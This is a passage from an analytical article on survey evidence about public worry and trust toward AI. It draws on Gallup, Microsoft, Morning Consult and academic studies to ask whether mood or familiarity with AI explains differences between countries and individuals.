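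Israel fits this explanation worst. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, about two-thirds of Israelis told Gallup they had felt worried for much of the previous day. Their mood may have improved by the time Gallup asked about AI in 2026, but Pew interviewed Israelis early in 2025, while the war was still going on, and found them the most excited about AI of the 25 countries it surveyed.

The worried Western countries also look quite content by another World Poll measure, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. The *World Happiness Report 2025* ranks 147 countries by their average rating, and the Netherlands came 5th, New Zealand 12th, Ireland 15th, Canada 18th, the United Kingdom 23rd and the United States 24th. Satisfied people can still have stressful days, so these ratings test mood only indirectly, but it is hard to call the Dutch, who rank second for worry about AI, an unhappy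 people.

The evidence on Malta is mixed. The Malta Independent's *Growing optimism on having a better life in a year's time* (2026) reports that 52.3% of respondents to an annual national survey expected a better life in a year, about five points more than the year before. Two months earlier, the newspaper's *Eurobarometer report shows higher anxiety levels among Maltese, PN says* (2026) reported that the opposition Nationalist Party blamed a declining quality of life for high anxiety in an EU survey. An opposition party has an interest in that explanation. Neither survey tested whether anxious people were the ones worried about AI.

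General mood can explain only part of Americans' worry about AI. If half of aware Americans feel a lot of stress on a typical day and 74% are worried about AI, at least 24% are worried about AI without being stressed. The real share is probably larger, since it would be exactly 24% only if every stressed person were also worried about AI. Mood could still explain some of the ten-point difference between the United States and Canada, because the difference is small and stress levels in the two countries may differ.

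### Egypt and Palestine

The results from Egypt and Palestine led Diego-Rosell to bring up general mood. Where worry and stress are already high, he told Gault, "some of that broader emotional climate may shape how they react" to AI. He also said Gallup's data cannot show how much of the response is about AI and how much is about people's wider circumstances. Gault then suggested the same might be true of Americans.

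Palestinians also have more specific reasons to fear AI. Gault notes that Israel has used AI to choose bombing targets in Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database that helps human analysts. Gallup's definition of AI gives everyday examples, but a Palestinian who has heard of these reports may well think of them when asked whether AI is worrying. The answer would then reflect a judgement about AI, based on one of its uses, rather than a general bad mood.

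Egypt is more puzzling. It was not at war, but it had been through a severe economic crisis. Annual inflation reached 38% in September 2023, and the currency lost more than a third of its value the following March. Egyptians also rate their lives very low, and the country ranked 135th in the *World Happiness Report 2025*. But hardship alone does not explain Egypt's result, because Bangladesh ranked 134th and Malawi 144th, and both are among the 34 countries where positive feelings lead.

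Egyptians may doubt AI's benefits more than they fear its dangers, which would mean that Egypt and the United States are among Gallup's three exceptions for different reasons. Few Egyptians expect AI mostly to help their country, and in GlobeScan's survey young Egyptians were much less likely than young Americans to call its dangers very serious. Older Egyptians could be more afraid than younger ones, though.

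Gallup could partly separate mood from views of AI, because the World Poll normally asks the same people about both. It could compare worry about AI among Egyptians, Palestinians, Americans and Singaporeans who had not felt worried the previous day. If the differences between countries remained, mood that day would not be their main cause. If they mostly disappeared, Diego-Rosell's suggestion would look much stronger, although some people might have been worried that day because of AI.

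## Whether using AI makes people less worried

Many people in the AI industry expect worry to fade as people get used to the technology. Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) gives this some support, showing that people tend to like nonsense words, unfamiliar written characters and photographs of faces more after seeing them more often. Someone who uses a chatbot every day also learns what it does well and where it fails. Walker's *Global AI Optimism Increases as Usage Grows* (2025) made this case for Google, using an earlier round of the company's survey with Ipsos.

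Daily users may instead be calmer than everyone else because people who already trust AI choose to use it and people who dislike it stay away. This selection would produce a gap even if using AI never changed anyone's mind. Gallup reports that doubts about usefulness, ethics and data security can discourage American employees from using AI tools they already have.

Age or education may also explain some of the difference. Poushter and colleagues found more concern among groups such as older and less educated people. If these groups also use AI less, daily users will seem less worried partly because they tend to be younger or more educated.

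### Daily users in Gallup's poll

Daily users make up 46% of adults in Singapore, 35% in China and, according to Begeek, 29% in Canada. Gallup's term for the levels of use, "adoption ladder", suggests that people move up towards frequent use. Gallup interviewed each person only once, so its results show who uses AI at each level but not how people change as they use it more.

Daily users are generally less worried than other people in the same country. Antipov gives the share of aware adults who are worried in two countries:

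| Country | Daily users | Less frequent users | Never used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 80% | 74% |
| Canada | 54% | 72% | 69% |

The pattern is much clearer in Canada than in the United States, where daily users are only six points less worried than people who have never used AI. If each group had about 300 people, the margin of error for that difference would be about seven points, so it could be due to chance. The 12-point difference between daily and less frequent users is probably real.

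In both countries the less frequent users are the most worried, though the gap between them and people who have never used AI is also small enough to be due to chance. If using AI steadily reduced worry, less frequent users should worry less than people who have never used it, but there is no sign of that here.

Selection could produce this pattern, because how often people use AI depends partly on what they thought of it when they tried it. If seven of ten occasional users are worried and two of the three calm ones start using AI every day, seven of the eight remaining occasional users are worried. The worried share of occasional users rises from 70% to 88% without anyone changing their mind.

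*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) analysed a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 American employees. The share who used AI frequently rose from under 10% in 2023 to over 27% in early 2026. Since 2024, most of that growth has come from occasional users using AI more often, not from people new to it.

Even if the whole difference in worry came from using AI, most Americans would still be worried if they used it more. If every American who is aware of AI used it daily and worried as much as today's daily users, 68% would be worried, one point more than in the Netherlands now. In Canada, the same change would lower the share from 64% to 54%.

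People who use AI a lot can also be more worried about particular harms. In an earlier American survey, Gallup (2025) defined frequent users as people who had used five or six AI-enabled products in the past week. These users were more positive than other people about AI in medical diagnosis and treatment, but more negative about its effect on misinformation, which 75% of them expected to be harmful.

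### Trust in AI's answers

Use goes together with trust much more closely than with low worry. According to Antipov, the share of Americans who highly trust AI to provide accurate information is:

- 45% of daily users;
- 26% of weekly users;
- 15% of people who use it less often;
- 8% of people who have never used it.

The difference between daily users and people who have never used AI is 37 points for trust and six for worry.

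The difference in trust is probably partly because people who expect wrong answers from AI have little reason to ask it questions. Experience could also explain part of the difference, if people check the answers and find them usually right. Diego-Rosell told Gault that causality is "the biggest unanswered question" in the results.

Among Americans who use AI daily, 45% highly trust its accuracy. The rest may still find it useful for drafting a letter or suggesting ideas, where they can judge the result themselves. Since 68% of daily users worry about AI, at least 13% both worry about it and highly trust its answers, because the two shares add up to 113%.

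Gallup's trust question covers only accuracy, so someone can rely on a chatbot's answers and still worry about safety, fairness or privacy. Doubts about accuracy seem to be a small part of Americans' worry, because daily users trust the answers far more than other people do but are not far less worried.

Across the 37 countries, a median of 36% of adults who are aware of AI have high trust in its answers. These adults include people who have never used AI, and they lower the figure if they are as distrustful elsewhere as in the United States. If so, two countries whose users trust AI equally could have quite different results because one has fewer users. In a country that matched the medians for both awareness and trust, about 29% of all adults would have high trust in AI's answers.

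### Why countries can differ from individuals

Gault writes that positive feelings increased as AI adoption increased in a country. But Gallup has only one round of results, so the claim can only be based on comparing countries with more and fewer users, which does not show that people became more positive as use grew.

Worry can be higher in countries where more people use AI daily, even if the daily users themselves are less worried. Daily use averages 29% in the seven countries of the worried West and 17% in the other thirty, but daily users in the United States and Canada are less worried than other people in their countries.

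An invented example with 100 aware adults in each of two countries shows how this can happen:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 30 | 10 |
| Worried daily users | 18 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| Other people | 70 | 90 |
| Worried other people | 49 (70%) | 36 (40%) |
| All worried people | 67 | 39 |

In both countries, daily users are ten points less worried than other people. Country A has three times as many daily users as Country B, but its worried total is still far higher because people there worry more whether or not they use AI. If Country B also had 30 daily users and the rates stayed the same, its worried total would fall only from 39 to 37. The large difference between the countries must have some other cause, such as fear for jobs or distrust of government.

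Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages for groups is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist William Robinson gave the classic example in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). In the 1930 census, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, but immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was already high.

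### Gallup's and Microsoft's counts of users

Microsoft estimated that 64.3% of working-age people in Singapore and 33.0% in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026).

Gallup asks people about their AI use, while Microsoft estimates use from anonymised data on activity on its own platforms. Microsoft adjusts these data for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems, according to its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It counts people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product at least once in the period, whereas Gallup has no upper age limit. Microsoft's estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

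Microsoft's figure for Singapore is consistent with Gallup's. Microsoft's 64.3% for use within three months falls between Gallup's 79% for any use and 46% for daily use.

The figures fit less well for Canada. Microsoft's estimate of AI use in the first quarter was 37.3%, only eight points above Gallup's figure for daily use. If both were right, more than three-quarters of Canadians who used AI that quarter would have used it every day, which seems too many.

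Microsoft's American estimate is also low compared with what people tell pollsters. In an earlier Gallup survey, 41% of American adults said they did not use generative AI at all, so about 59% used it at least occasionally. Some people may overstate their use or count AI summaries in a search engine. Microsoft may also undercount use on phones, where it presumably has to estimate much of the activity from other data.

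The table compares Microsoft's first-quarter estimates with worry in Gallup's poll for the most worried countries. It omits Malta, which is not in Microsoft's published top 25.

| Country | Used AI in the quarter | Worried, among aware adults |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 48.4% | 60% |
| New Zealand | 43.0% | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% | 63% |
| Netherlands | 42.1% | 67% |
| Canada | 37.3% | 64% |
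| United States | 31.3% | 74% |

Among the six countries, those with more AI users are less worried, with only Canada and the Netherlands out of order. The differences in worry are too large for AI use alone to explain, though the pattern is consistent with familiarity reducing worry. The share of people who use AI is 17 points higher in Ireland than in the United States. Even if all of those extra users were daily users, and each was 18 points less likely to be worried (the difference between daily and less frequent users in Canada), worry would be only about three points lower in Ireland, but it is 14 points lower. Six countries chosen for their high worry are also too few to establish a general rule.

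### Panels and experiments

A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, could show whether worry falls after someone starts using AI every day. The Gallup panel that Makridis analysed could be used this way if Gallup asked its members about worry in each round. Even then, something else might both increase a person's AI use and reduce their worry, such as a new job in which AI is useful and redundancy is unlikely.

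In a February 2026 study of 23,717 American employees, Gallup found that managers' support plays a key role in whether people use AI. Some people therefore use it because of where they work, not because they already liked it. Researchers could reduce the problem of selection by comparing similar employees under keen and reluctant managers, although a keen manager might also make people more afraid for their jobs.

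Existing panel research is only indirectly relevant. Giuntella, König and Stella (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*, used German data from 2000 to 2020 and found little sign that working in an occupation exposed to AI had harmed people's mental health. They studied well-being, not worry about AI, and their data end before ChatGPT appeared.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Noy and Zhang removed selection effects by randomly choosing which half of about 450 professionals got access to ChatGPT for short writing tasks. Those with access worked about 40% faster and wrote better texts. They also became both more excited and more concerned about automation.

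That result is evidence against the simple claim that using AI makes people less worried. Using ChatGPT made people more enthusiastic but no less worried, perhaps because they saw how well it could do their work. In a poll with a separate yes/no question for each feeling, such a change could raise both the positive and negative totals. But the experiment was short and ChatGPT was new, so it can't show how people feel after a year of daily use.

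Researchers had a similar debate about nanotechnology. Polls found that Americans who knew more about it viewed it more favourably, and some experts expected support to grow with awareness. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this in *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology* (2009) by giving some participants balanced information about it. Support did not rise overall. Participants divided according to their existing values, and those who already favoured technology seemed more likely to have learned about nanotechnology on their own. Reading about a technology is different from using it, but the study shows how familiarity can appear to increase support when supporters were already more likely to become familiar with the technology.

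### Knowing how AI works

Using AI often is also different from understanding it. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 2025, Tully, Longoni and Appel compared countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it.

People with less knowledge of AI were more interested in it, even though they tended to see it as less capable and less ethical, and to fear its effects more. The researchers attribute this interest to a sense of magic, because someone who doesn't know how a program writes a poem is more likely to feel awe when it does. The link between less knowledge and greater interest weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as analysing test results.

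If Tully and colleagues are right, teaching people how AI works could make them both less keen to use it and less afraid of it. Their findings don't contradict Gallup's, because a daily user may know very little about how a chatbot works. But they make it harder to treat willingness to use AI as a sign of comfort, since people can be eager to try something that frightens them.

### Countries where use has grown

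Americans have recently been using AI more but trusting it less, the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity brought comfort. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), a study for the polling company Morning Consult, reports that the share of Americans who use AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. The share who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. Over the same period, the share who felt positive about AI fell from 44% to 37%, while the share who felt negative rose from 27% to 37%.

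In Morning Consult's longer series, people's average net trust in ten AI brands to do the right thing rose from 6.2 in January 2025 to 12.1 that October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Trust grew alongside use for most of 2025. Laughlin notes that the fall coincided with news of layoffs attributed to AI, privacy and mental health incidents involving chatbots, and deepfakes. Using AI could have reassured some people while the news alarmed others.

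Comparing countries helps because AI use has grown in nearly all of them. The table shows Microsoft's estimates of how much AI use changed between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Laughlin's figures for how much net trust in ChatGPT changed between April 2025 and April 2026.

| Country | Change in AI use, in points | Change in net trust in ChatGPT, in points |
|---|---|---|
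| South Korea | +6.4 | +4.9 |
| France | +3.8 | +4.7 |
| United Kingdom | +3.3 | +4.6 |
| United States | +3.0 | −1.4 |
| Sweden | +2.8 | +4.6 |
| Australia | +2.6 | −6.5 |
| Germany | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| Poland | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| Spain | +2.4 | +4.0 |
| Italy | +2.4 | +3.7 |
| Canada | +2.3 | −3.1 |

Use grew in all eleven countries, and trust rose in eight. In Australia and Germany, use grew by almost the same amount, but trust fell sharply in one and rose in the other. More use does not seem to guarantee more trust, but the two often rise together. In Japan, trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini also rose as the number of users grew.

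People can trust a chatbot and still be uncomfortable with AI in general. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues compared surveys of about 1,500 people in Switzerland before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The share who found the use of AI in decisions about people "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. The Swiss had more experience with AI by then, but they had also seen much more news about it.

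Google's own survey no longer supports Walker's argument so well, because in the next round use kept growing and excitement did not.

South Koreans have come to use and trust chatbots more without becoming more comfortable with AI's growing place in daily life. The country is a useful case because many people there started using AI for reasons unrelated to their opinion of it. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the growth in use to government policy, much better performance in Korean and a craze for AI images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Use rose from about 26% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026. Trust in ChatGPT rose by about five points in the year to April 2026, and trust in Gemini rose by 26 points. Yet by 2026, Pew's surveys no longer found more South Koreans mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned.
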